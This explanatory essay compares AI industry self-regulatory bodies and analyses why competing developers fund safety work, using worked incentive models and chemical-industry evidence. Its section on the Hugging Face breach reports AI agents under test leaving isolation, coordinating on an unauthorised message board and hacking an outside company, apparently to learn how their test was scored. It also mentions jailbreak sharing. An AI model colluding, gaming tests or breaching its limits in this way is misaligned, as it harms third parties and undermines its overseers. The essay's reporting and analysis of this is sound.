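# Industry self-regulatory bodies that set AI safety standards

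## What is an industry self-regulatory body, and which ones exist for AI?

An industry self-regulatory body is an organisation that companies in the same industry run or fund to set rules for them. Some only publish advice. Others decide who may join, inspect their members, and fine or expel those that break the rules. Stockbrokers, chemical manufacturers and nuclear power operators all have such bodies, and AI developers have founded several since 2016.

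The idea is old. A short history in BBB National Programs' *Trade Associations and the Growing Role of Industry Self-Regulation* goes back to the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, under which the US government encouraged trade associations to write "codes of fair competition". The Supreme Court later struck the Act down, but associations multiplied after the Second World War, and many took on training, certification and industry standards. (BBB National Programs is a US non-profit that runs self-regulation schemes itself, so one should expect it to like the model.)

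An AI self-regulatory body is mainly supposed to reduce external harm, which is harm to people who are neither the company nor its customers, and which the company does not pay for. When a bar plays loud music until three in the morning, for example, the owner and the drinkers benefit, but the family upstairs loses sleep without compensation. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* mentions a newer case, AI agents that have hacked into other businesses. This can happen to a business that has never bought anything from the agents' developer.

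A body that tries to reduce external harm soon faces free-riding, in which companies benefit from their industry's reputation for safety without contributing to the work that earned it. For example, if nine of the ten food stalls in a market share the cost of a hygiene inspector, shoppers who hear that the market is clean will buy from all ten. The tenth stallholder saves the fee, and if enough of the others notice, everyone will stop paying for the inspector.

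Most of these AI rules concern frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability of their time. Which models qualify changes constantly as new ones are released. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by several large AI developers, needs a more precise definition because it uses the term to decide who can be a member. It counts a general-purpose model as a frontier model if the model outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, either on a range of ordinary benchmarks or on assessments of high-risk capabilities. A company that releases a model in December 2026 therefore only has to beat models that were already in wide use in December 2025. The Forum says it deliberately made the definition broad to include more firms that could contribute to its work. The standard rises automatically as models improve, so a company that stopped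 improving its models would no longer meet it once its rivals' better models had been in wide use for a year.

### What such a body can do

A self-regulatory body has up to four functions: it can write rules, admit members, check that members follow the rules, and punish those that don't.

A self-regulatory body's rules can be anything from a paper on good practice to a code that members accept as a contract. Any such rule should be judged mainly by whether an outsider could tell that a company had broken it. Admission requirements deserve more attention than they get, because the public learns something from a company's membership only if the company had to commit to something to join, such as following the body's rules. Checks on compliance range from a questionnaire that members fill in about themselves to a third-party audit, in which an organisation that the company does not control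 examines its models or practices. Penalties, from mildest to most severe, are a private letter, publication of the breach, fines and expulsion.

These functions depend on each other. A body can't fairly punish breaches it can't detect, and it can't check compliance with a rule that is too vague to break. Expulsion is an effective penalty only if members value their membership.

An example from BBB National Programs' history has most of the features of a self-regulatory body. The US association for companies that buy and collect debts certifies collection agencies, law firms and brokers against requirements stricter than the law. It also has an appeal board, which suggests that it sometimes refuses certification.

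### What is not a self-regulatory body

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, a policy that ties safeguards to the measured capabilities of their models. Each company writes and interprets its own framework and can change it without anyone else's approval. Competitors have no vote on the text and no formal right to complain about a breach.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a consensus standards organisation whose members are national standards bodies rather than companies. Experts from industry, government and universities draft a standard, and the national bodies vote on it. ISO does not inspect organisations for compliance. ISO/IEC 42001, its standard for managing AI inside an organisation, is voluntary, though a company can pay an independent certifier to audit it against the standard. Where to draw the line between standards organisations and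 industry self-regulation is partly a matter of judgement. BBB National Programs, for example, counts American standards organisations such as ANSI and ASTM as part of industry self-regulation. The distinction is still useful because an industry can have a great deal of influence in ISO without running it.

A government regulator's rules bind every company that the law covers, including those that would never have volunteered. In co-regulation, which falls between government regulation and self-regulation, an industry body writes or enforces rules and a government agency approves, supervises or can override that body.

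Voluntary cooperation with a government is different again. In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order allowing developers to give the government limited access to certain frontier models for a short period before release. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) argues that this falls short of self-regulation. Review lets officials and companies exchange information and spot risks, but accountability usually requires standards, transparency, independent evaluation and a way to compare a company's conduct with its commitments. This is a narrower definition of self-regulation than "an organisation with rules for its members", and some of the AI bodies below meet only the broader one.

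### Pledges without a body

The arrangement most easily mistaken for self-regulation is the joint pledge, in which companies agree on a text but take no further action together. Companies made two large joint pledges in the last weeks of 2026.

On 9 November, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting of about fifty participants, in person and by video link, that ended with the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists the signatories: the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway; ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Hugging Face; and four civil society groups. The US treasury secretary attended, but the United States did not sign. BetaKit noted that China, Google and Meta did not sign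 either.

The promises are fairly concrete. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers promised to tell the public about the capabilities, limits and known risks of their systems, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, create ways to shut them down, and strengthen internal oversight. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format in a shared public repository. An inspector could check some of these promises, such as the shutdown mechanism, but the text doesn't provide for one. The French presidency's communiqué also had neither a timetable nor a sanctions regime (Libnanews, 2026), so a company that signs and then does nothing faces embarrassment at most. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained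 that the Call lacked teeth.

The Dumfries House Principles are looser still. King Charles III launched these ten principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, after a September meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland and a series of confidential talks arranged by the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity concerned with transatlantic relations. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon as participants in the drafting. Under the principles, prudence at the technological frontier is common sense, AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and people should share its benefits and burdens fairly. The National quoted a line closer to a rule: "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms," but nobody has the job of deciding what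 is proportionate. The drafters left absolute limits on the most dangerous matters (biological weapons, AI that copies itself, attacks on critical systems) to governments, writing that such limits would need international agreement.

In a statement carried by IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the foundation said it did not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. Press accounts disagree on whether the companies signed. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites the BBC and calls them signatories. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), a weaker source, reports that the companies helped to draft the text and agreed to it, but that none formally signed and that no reporting duty exists. The disagreement hardly matters, because signing has no practical consequences. A membership organisation would have a definite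 record of who had joined, because it has to bill its members.

### The AI bodies compared

Six operating organisations and one planned one come closest to self-regulation in AI. They cover quite different subjects, and most do much less than a stockbrokers' regulator would. The table lists early members or board members for the Partnership on AI, MLCommons, the Coalition for Secure AI and C2PA, because membership changes from year to year.

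| Body | Founded | Members | Funding | Subject | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | 2016 | Founders: Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM, Microsoft; later also charities, universities and media organisations | Company contributions and philanthropic grants | Responsible AI in general, including synthetic media and work | Writes guidance and admits partners; collects case studies but does not audit; no penalties |
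| MLCommons | 2020 | First board: people from Alibaba, Facebook, Google, Intel, Nvidia and Harvard | Membership fees | Benchmarks for speed and, more recently, safety | Writes tests, admits members, measures products; no penalties |
| C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity) | 2021 | Founders: Adobe, Arm, BBC, Intel, Microsoft, Truepic | Membership fees | Labels that record where an image, video or sound file came from | Writes a technical standard, admits members, checks products for conformity; can withhold recognition from a product |
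| Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI; Amazon and Meta joined in 2024 | Member fees | Severe public safety and security risks from frontier models | Identifies good practice, admits members by a capability test; checking and punishing are not among its mandates |
| Coalition for Secure AI | 2024 | Founders include Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia, PayPal, Anthropic and OpenAI | Sponsors' fees | Protecting AI systems against attack | Writes guidance and tools, admits sponsors; no audits or penalties |
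| Appia Foundation | June 2026 | Thirteen at launch, including Arm, Google, Mastercard, Microsoft, OpenAI, Schneider Electric and Siemens | Not stated at launch | Showing that AI systems conform to standards and laws | Writes specifications and test criteria for others to use in checking; admits members; no announced penalties |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned for the end of 2026 or early 2027 | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning it | Not known | Safety of frontier models | Would write rules on testing and incident reports and set qualifications for auditors; whether it would test models itself is undecided; penalties not known |

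The Frontier Model Forum is the only industry body in operation that limits membership to companies building frontier models. It is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business leagues and trade associations, although it says it does not lobby. Representatives of the member firms sit on its board. An August 2026 copy of its home page names only the four founding companies, but this may be a list of founders rather than of all members. Its mandates are to identify good practice, advance the science of AI safety, and help companies, governments and researchers share information. These mandates make it a self-regulatory body under the broad definition. It probably isn't one under the stricter definition from BBB National Programs, because nobody independent is responsible for checking whether members keep their commitments.

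The existing bodies check only products, if they check anything. MLCommons has a safety benchmark called AILuminate, which gives a chatbot thousands of hazardous prompts and grades the answers on a five-step scale. C2PA runs a conformance programme for the cameras and software that attach its labels. Buyers can learn something useful about a product from either check, but neither shows whether a laboratory kept a dangerous model on a secure server or stopped a training run when its own policy required it.

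Appia is a borderline case between a self-regulatory body and a standards organisation. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts it, announced a set of modular specifications that turn broad international standards into criteria an assessor can apply. Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* illustrates the need for these with the example of a recruitment tool. One company develops the language model, a second adapts it to judging candidates, a third connects it to the employer's personnel system, and the employer's staff configure it. If a rejected candidate asks why the tool rejected them, it is unclear which of the four has to answer. Under Appia's scheme, each would show that its own part meets the relevant modules and pass the evidence down the chain, so that nobody has to repeat the whole assessment.

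Companies that supply the models and chips are thus among the founders of a body whose criteria auditors may one day apply to them, as Clubic also points out. The founding members also include two organisations that assess AI systems and Armilla AI, an insurer whose business depends on judging which AI systems are a good risk. Appia therefore has some members with a commercial reason to want meaningful criteria. An advisory council with academics, governments and civil society is supposed to follow. New members can still join, and at least one, OPAQUE (2026), did so within a month. It sells tools for verifying how AI systems behave.

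The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would go furthest of the seven bodies if it is set up as planned. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It is modelled on FINRA, which oversees US stockbrokers, though The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies are going ahead without government oversight. The intended functions listed in the table come from Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, a second-hand account of The Information's reporting, and the companies could still change any of them before launch.

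## Why would competing companies pay to prevent harm to others?

The companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI compete with one another, and preventing harm to outsiders takes money and time. It isn't obvious why they would do it, let alone agree to make one another do it.

Companies prevent some harms without any encouragement. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of chatbots that make up facts. Customers dislike this, so a developer that fixed it would win business from competitors. Companies have less commercial reason to prevent rare disasters, especially those that mostly hurt outsiders, because they would have little to show customers for the money they spent.

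An industry association can do more to prevent harm than companies acting alone, because one company's accident often harms its competitors too, for example by making customers distrust all of them. A single company has no reason to care about its rivals' losses, but an association of all the rivals does. Economists would say that the association internalises this spillover between firms, meaning that its members take account of a cost that each would otherwise ignore. However, the association has reason to count harm to outsiders only to the extent that something turns it into a loss for members, such as a court judgment, a new law or a loss of public trust.

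### A worked example

Suppose that five companies develop frontier models, and that each has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident if it does nothing to prevent one. Each unit of safety effort costs $1bn and removes about 63% of the remaining risk, so one unit brings the probability down to 3.7% and two units bring it down to 1.4%. In general, x units leave a probability of 0.1·e^(−x). (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

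A sensible developer would minimise the sum of its spending and its expected loss, which is x + L × 0.1·e^(−x), where L is the loss in billions of dollars that it counts. It should keep spending as long as another dollar of effort prevents more than a dollar of expected loss. At any point, a little more effort reduces the expected loss at a rate of L times the remaining probability, so the developer should stop when L times the probability equals 1. The probability it chooses is therefore 1/L. (If L is below 10, even the first dollar isn't worth spending.)

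Now suppose that an accident costs the developer itself $50bn, each of its four rivals $25bn, and people outside the industry $1,000bn.

| Who decides | Loss counted | Spending per developer | Accident probability left | Expected harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | $50bn | $1.6bn | 2% | $20bn |
| An association of all five | $150bn | $2.7bn | 0.67% | $6.7bn |
| The association, with members liable for a fifth of the outside harm | $350bn | $3.6bn | 0.29% | $2.9bn |
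| Society as a whole | $1,150bn | $4.7bn | 0.087% | $0.87bn |

The association gives no weight to outsiders, but it still cuts their expected harm by two thirds, because the effort that protects rivals also protects everyone else. An accident remains almost eight times as likely as society would want. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends regulation partly on the assumption that developers' incentives don't match the public interest, and this gap is one way to understand that assumption.

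The example also shows the size of the incentive to free-ride. A developer that raises its spending from $1.6bn to $2.7bn spends an extra $1.1bn but cuts its own expected losses by only about $0.7bn, leaving it roughly $0.4bn worse off. It also gains $1.3bn because the other four developers do the same, but it would still gain this if it quietly went back to spending $1.6bn.

The example so far assumes that safety effort costs the same whatever competitors do. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) points out that a company that invests more in safety also releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who would have funded its next model. If these losses double the cost of each unit of effort to $2bn, a developer acting alone will reduce the accident probability only to 4% instead of 2%. A rule that delays all five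 developers equally would remove most of this extra cost. Companies might therefore want a shared rule even if accidents had no spillovers, although the rule would help them much less if a strong competitor refused to join.

### Shared reputation

Some of the best evidence on spillovers comes from the chemical industry. In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. In late 1989, the American chemical industry's trade association began issuing the codes of Responsible Care, a self-regulation programme. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) studied how much accidents at one company cost the others before Bhopal, between Bhopal and Responsible Care, and after Responsible Care began.

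Their sample contained 735 companies with chemical operations from 1980 to 2000. They searched news reports for accidents and kept 92, leaving out Bhopal itself as too extreme, accidents that injured nobody, and accidents that coincided with other important news about the company. They then estimated how each of the other companies' shares usually moved with the stock market, and measured how far the shares departed from this pattern in the five days after an accident. If a company's shares usually rise 1% when the market rises 1%, but this time they didn't move, they did 1% worse than expected.

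Before Bhopal, the average accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it lowered them by about 1.1%, and afterward the loss was negligible. The companies that had the accidents lost about 1% on average over the whole period. So in the years just after Bhopal, an accident seems to have hurt competitors about as much, in percentage terms, as accidents usually hurt the company responsible.

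These losses are small, and Barnett and King don't claim these losses were enough to make the industry regulate itself. They think companies feared another big accident. A vice president of Dow Chemical recalled the lesson of Bhopal as "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt." The nuclear industry shows how large such losses can get. Trout recounts that after the Fukushima accident of 2011, nearly all of Japan's reactors stayed shut for several years, though most had not had an accident.

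Share prices can't show whether Responsible Care made chemical plants safer, and earlier studies found that its members did not reduce pollution any faster than other companies. Barnett and King suggest that communication, rather than safer plants, explains their results. Members gave thousands of plant tours and told local officials about the risks, so the public would have learned little that was new or frightening from an accident. The results fit this fairly well, since accidents at member companies were the ones that became less damaging to the rest of the industry. But the researchers did not measure how much members communicated, and something else might have changed around 1989. They did check whether the public had forgotten about Bhopal, and found no good evidence of it.

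If they are right, the worked example is incomplete. It assumes that an association can reduce its members' losses only by preventing accidents, but a real association can also make each accident less damaging to the other members' reputations. Suppose that a publicity campaign reduces each rival's loss from $25bn to $5bn. The members' total loss from an accident then falls from $150bn to $70bn, and the association will accept an accident probability of 1.4% instead of 0.67%. The members are better off, but everybody else faces about twice the risk. A fall in spillovers is therefore not evidence that accidents have fallen. Openness does have other benefits, such as helping a plant's neighbours prepare for a leak.

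Non-members seem to have benefited as much as members, since membership gave a company no measurable extra protection when an accident happened elsewhere. This makes it puzzling that companies joined at all. Chemical companies buy a great deal from one another, so large ones may have pressed their suppliers to join, but Barnett and King found only anecdotes to support this. In AI, Nvidia would be well placed to apply such pressure, as its chips power the vast majority of AI systems, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, seems unlikely to try, since in September he called the AI companies' warnings about their own technology irresponsible.

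A body could also benefit only its members by convincing the public that they are safer than other companies. For this to work, membership must cost too much for careless companies, an independent party must check compliance, and the public must be able to reward members, for example by buying from them. Responsible Care had no independent certification in its early years. An AI body with serious third-party audits might therefore protect its members better than Responsible Care did, and give companies a selfish reason to join.

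### Fear of regulation

Investors' fears after an accident probably include new regulation, which usually affects a whole industry. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the costs of failing to self-regulate often fall on the industry as a group. For example, the US government couldn't tell which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so its clean-up programme charged all chemical producers a fee.

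Companies can respond to the threat of a law before an accident happens. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) describes how voluntary restraint can prevent a law, because organising and lobbying for one is expensive. Suppose a strict law would be worth $10bn to its supporters and the campaign for it would cost them $3bn. If companies voluntarily provide $8bn of the benefit, the campaign could win only the remaining $2bn, which is less than it would cost. The companies avoid the law, and the public still gets most of what it wanted.

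Maxwell and colleagues tested this on releases of toxic chemicals. They measured the threat of regulation by membership of conservation groups, and found that companies released less when the threat was greater. For people outside the industry, this is more encouraging than the share-price evidence, because pollution itself went down. But people who join conservation groups may also boycott companies or complain to plant managers, so some of the reduction could have come from a fear of losing customers.

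Less encouragingly, the theory also gives companies a reason to lobby. In the example, they need to provide only slightly more than $7bn of benefit, and they would need to provide even less if campaigning were more expensive. They can make it more expensive by lobbying against regulation. Barnett and King mention joint lobbying as another way an association can hold off regulation. If lobbying raised the cost of a successful campaign from $3bn to $6bn, voluntary measures worth a little over $4bn would be enough to prevent it. An association that fears regulation will therefore probably both improve its members' safety and hire better lobbyists.

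The threat of regulation also has to last. Trout reports an argument that the American nuclear industry's safety body has stayed effective partly because tighter regulation has always been possible.

### Liability and insurance

Courts can give companies a more direct reason to prevent harm to others by making them pay for the harm they cause. In the worked example, liability for a fifth of the outside harm adds $200bn to the loss that the association counts, which lowers the accident probability from 0.67% to 0.29%. Even without an association, a single developer with the same liability would count a loss of $250bn and choose a probability of 0.4%, lower than the association's 0.67% without liability.

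A company can't pay more than it has. If the $50bn the developer stands to lose is everything it owns, a judgment for another $200bn makes no difference to it, and it will keep accepting a 2% chance of an accident. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

Thomas expects AI developers to discount their liability for catastrophes for this reason. Trout concluded in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay $20bn, which is about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company, but that paying it might have bankrupted several of the startups. Thomas and Trout have accidents of different sizes in mind, so they disagree less than it might seem. In the worked example, $20bn is only 2% of the harm to outsiders, and adding it to the association's losses would reduce the accident probability only from 0.67% to 0.59%.

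Trout also doubts that inability to pay is the main problem. Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not run their companies much differently if the law required OpenAI and xAI to keep $20bn in cash at all times in case of a major accident. Many leaders in the industry say that advanced AI will decide the future of humanity, and somebody who believes this may care more about building it first than about any sum of money. This is also a problem for the worked example, which assumes that companies weigh safety only against financial losses.

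Insurance gives a company less reason to avoid accidents because somebody else will pay for them, which economists call moral hazard. But the insurer then has a reason to prevent them, and it can charge careless companies more, inspect them, or refuse to cover them until they take certain precautions. Trout thinks insurers could do the most good by preventing catastrophes, where competition gives developers the least reason to be careful.

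Insurers currently avoid covering most catastrophes. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Thomas notes that the entire pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500m, while a single commercial aircraft is insured for at least $750m.

Trout therefore wants a law that would require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, which is an insurer that its policyholders own. Each developer would help to pay for the others' accidents and have a vote in choosing the mutual's board. The mutual would in effect become the industry's self-regulatory body. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though it did not fund the research.)

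The details of such a scheme would matter a lot. Since 1975, American nuclear operators have had to share the cost of a major accident at any operator's plant, but they pay only after it happens. This gave each operator a financial reason to care about safety at the others' plants, but they did not create an effective safety body until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Trout suspects that companies respond more to an annual premium than to a bill that may never arrive.

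### Would a broader association care more about outsiders?

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), the economist Mancur Olson argued that interest groups behave better when they include more of the people their actions affect. He called these broader groups "encompassing." A narrow lobby whose members earn 1% of a country's income bears only about 1% of the damage it does to the economy, so it has little reason to hold back. If its members earned a third of the country's income, they would bear about a third of the damage and would be much more careful.

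Olson's argument gives only limited support to an industry-wide association. It depends on the group including the people who suffer the damage, and an industry association consists of the companies that cause it. The association in the worked example counts three times as much of the loss as a single developer does, but even with every developer as a member, it counts only $150bn of the $1,150bn total, or 13%. If a sixth company entered the market and joined, the association would count another $25bn at most.

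The association could do more to prevent harm to others by admitting likely victims, such as banks and hospitals whose computers an AI agent might attack, or the companies that insure them. One of Appia's thirteen founding members is an insurer, which is a small step in this direction. But one insurer can't outvote the other twelve members, and future victims who don't yet know they will be harmed have little reason to pay a membership fee.

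One reason may be that developers are likely victims themselves. CNA quotes Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind researcher, who believes that AI could kill everyone. If he is right, the people who run AI companies have as much to lose as anybody else, which might lead them to agree on strict rules quickly. But a purely selfish developer would try no harder to prevent the death of all humanity than to prevent the deaths of its own staff and owners. Developers may also disagree about how likely such a disaster is, or think it is more likely if a less careful rival gets ahead.

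Even unselfish developers would benefit from an association. Suppose all five want only what is best for humanity, and each has an independent 10% chance of mistaking a certain dangerous model for a safe one and releasing it. The chance that at least one of them does so is 41%, and one release may be enough to cause a disaster. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Developers could reduce the danger by comparing their evidence before any of them releases a model. Trout thought the Frontier Model Forum might be the beginning of such cooperation, but that it had a very long way to go.

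### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an account the following month, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that they probably did so mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. Hugging Face had done nothing to provoke the attack, so this is a clear case of external harm. It is also an unusually simple case, because investigators could trace the attack to one developer.

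If AI companies share a reputation, the breach should have hurt OpenAI's competitors, but it is hard to tell whether it did. Barnett and King's method requires listed shares, which Anthropic did not have, and Google's share price depends on many things besides AI safety. Barnett and King would probably have excluded the case anyway because of other news. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests, Anadolu Agency reported. If customers trusted Anthropic less by August, those break-ins could have been the only reason.

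The official response doesn't settle the question either. In September, Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI rather than the industry. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating several developers, but according to another Axios report, that investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach.

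Competitors could even have gained from the breach if some of OpenAI's customers switched to them. Such gains would weaken self-regulation. Suppose each rival in the worked example gains $5bn from an accident instead of losing $25bn. The association then counts a loss of only $30bn and accepts an accident probability of 3.3%, higher than the 2% the developer would choose on its own.

The industry then planned the Standards Authority, which looks more like the behaviour of companies that expect to share the blame. CNA traces the idea to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who called in July for an American organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release, mostly at the industry's expense. The breach happened the same month, so it may have built support for the idea without having inspired it.

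Altman explained his support for joint action much as the Dow executive had. He said people get "very scared" at any suggestion that some in the industry might not do the right thing. He also called accidents unavoidable and wanted companies to report them openly and learn from them quickly. Such reports could prevent later accidents if other developers have to fix the same weakness in their own systems. Otherwise, like the chemical industry's plant tours, they might mainly make the next accident less shocking.

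Fear of regulation explains the timing less well. Senator Bernie Sanders was calling for binding international rules in place of voluntary standards, but President Donald Trump seemed to disagree. Huang thanked him during a phone call for "seeing through" the warnings about AI. If the theory of Maxwell and colleagues is right, companies facing such a weak threat should offer little self-regulation. Perhaps the three developers were thinking of a future government, or of laws outside the United States. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of using safety as cover for a "cartel".

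## How do competitors write a shared safety rule?

Companies that want a shared safety rule still have to agree on its wording, and each will prefer wording that suits its own models. The Frontier Model Forum's work on biological weapons is a good example because the Forum has published documents from several stages of it.

The Frontier Model Forum's six members control it through a board that has one representative from each and oversees the executive director, Chris Meserole. At least four of the six representatives work in policy or public affairs, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). They can probably judge how a regulator would read a draft, but they need colleagues to tell them whether a test works. In a 2024 version of *Our mission*, the Forum wrote that a global advisory board would also inform its work. It has since dropped that sentence, so outsiders may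 have no formal role in its governance.

The Frontier Model Forum's revenue was $3m in the 2025 financial year, up from $2m the year before. That is an average of $500,000 per member, which wouldn't pay for much independent testing, so the Forum depends on members for expertise and evidence. The 2024 conditions in the Forum's *Membership* require new members to commit to at least three years of funding, which makes it harder for them to block a draft by threatening to leave.

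### Choosing the risk

The Frontier Model Forum has four workstreams, which cover biology, cyber threats, the security of AI systems, and safety frameworks. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes four features that make a risk suitable for a safety framework. The model must add to the danger that existing tools create, the harm must be severe and large in scale (tens of billions of dollars, for example), there must be a credible path to that harm, and the harm must be potentially fast or irreversible.

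Biological weapons have all four features. A model might help someone make a weapon they could not have made using a search engine, an epidemic could kill a great many people, and nobody can recall a virus after releasing it. Of the four, a credible path is the hardest to establish. Developers and outside experts look for one through threat modelling. They start from a disaster and ask how a model could contribute to it, or from a model's abilities and ask how someone could misuse them.

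The companies that would have to pay for safeguards also decide which risks qualify. They can leave out a risk if they think the path to harm is too speculative, and the Forum admits that developers have limited evidence about such paths. The members largely agree on three subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act against human intentions. Each member's framework covers at least two of them. But as of the 2025 annual report, no workstream focused on AI systems that act against human intentions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 hacked skillfully and also ignored the limits of their test, but the Forum had a dedicated workstream only for the hacking.

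### Pooling the evidence

Experts from inside and outside the member companies met regularly in the biology workstream to discuss threat models, tests, thresholds and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum used these discussions to write three papers between December 2024 and May 2025.

The members also needed a legal agreement so that their experts could discuss information their employers might otherwise forbid them to reveal. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent about a year defining the agreement's scope with the companies' experts and lawyers. All the members signed it in March 2025. It covers weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

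Suppose a user finds a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, and gets the model to explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium. The developer can send the jailbreak through a confidential channel to the other members of the Frontier Model Forum, who can try it on their own models, fix the weakness, and add the jailbreak to their tests. Their agreement allows nine kinds of use, all connected with safety or security, so they can't use the jailbreak to advertise a rival's bad security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes these limits in detail.

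By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged jailbreak collections, safety protocols and information about security weaknesses, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum had also used shared information to write guidance on dual-use prompts, which are questions that a student and a terrorist might both ask. This is an achievement for competing companies, but sharing is voluntary. The update doesn't include figures for how much each company contributed, so the public can't tell from it whether any member takes the others' jailbreaks without sharing its own.

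The agreement also does little to inform governments. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after a particular kind of event, usually because a law requires it. It recommends that companies help define which incidents they must report, and that taking part in information sharing should not trigger a duty to report. The argument for the second is that company lawyers would advise engineers to keep quiet if telling a rival about a flaw meant telling a regulator too. This seems right, but it would be a bad reason to let companies keep serious incidents among themselves. A law could avoid the problem by requiring companies to report such incidents whether or not they have told their rivals.

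Members can also pay outsiders to produce evidence. The Forum's founding companies and several philanthropists support the $12m AI Safety Fund, which helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test. The test's 322 questions measure how well a model can solve practical problems in virus research. An independent organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. The industry's own body now manages money for research that could produce awkward findings about its members.

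### Drafting and settling disagreements

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging consensus among its members about thresholds, the points at which a company should examine a model more closely or strengthen its safeguards. The members agree that a model reaches an important threshold if it gives people with limited scientific expertise significantly more help in obtaining, producing or deploying biological threats than other available resources do.

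The staff seem to have found the consensus by comparing the members' frameworks and keeping the parts they shared. Members disagreed about almost everything else. They had no shared definition of "significantly", and they used different "available resources" for comparison. Some counted only help that would work reliably in a real laboratory. Several also had thresholds for help to trained scientists, but the consensus covers only people with little skill.

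A body that needs every member's consent can't easily adopt a rule stricter than its most reluctant member will accept. Vague words can hide this problem. If one company considers a 10% improvement significant and another only a 50% improvement, both can sign a text that says "significant" without having to change anything. The Forum describes discussion and consensus rather than votes, so outsiders can't tell whether a particular company resisted a stricter version. The Forum does acknowledge that the word is ambiguous and that members may want to define it.

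The members found it harder to agree on a baseline for comparisons. In its June 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum contrasts a fixed baseline, such as the resources people had in 2023, with a moving one that includes whatever is available now. A fixed baseline is easy to understand, but a company that keeps to it may lose business to rivals with weaker safeguards. With a moving baseline, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one, which the Forum calls "risk creep".

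The Forum left the question open but suggested that each developer could keep its standards at least as strict as the industry's current ones and share enough information for others to compare. This would stop one company from falling behind the rest, but all of them could still relax their standards together.

### Approval, publication and revision

Representatives of the members oversee everything that the Forum publishes, but most of its publications don't oblige those members to do anything.

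| Document | Content | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Issue briefs and technical reports | Descriptions of current practice, with recommendations | Nobody |
| Jailbreak Rating Framework, version 1.0 | A method for scoring jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks | Nobody |
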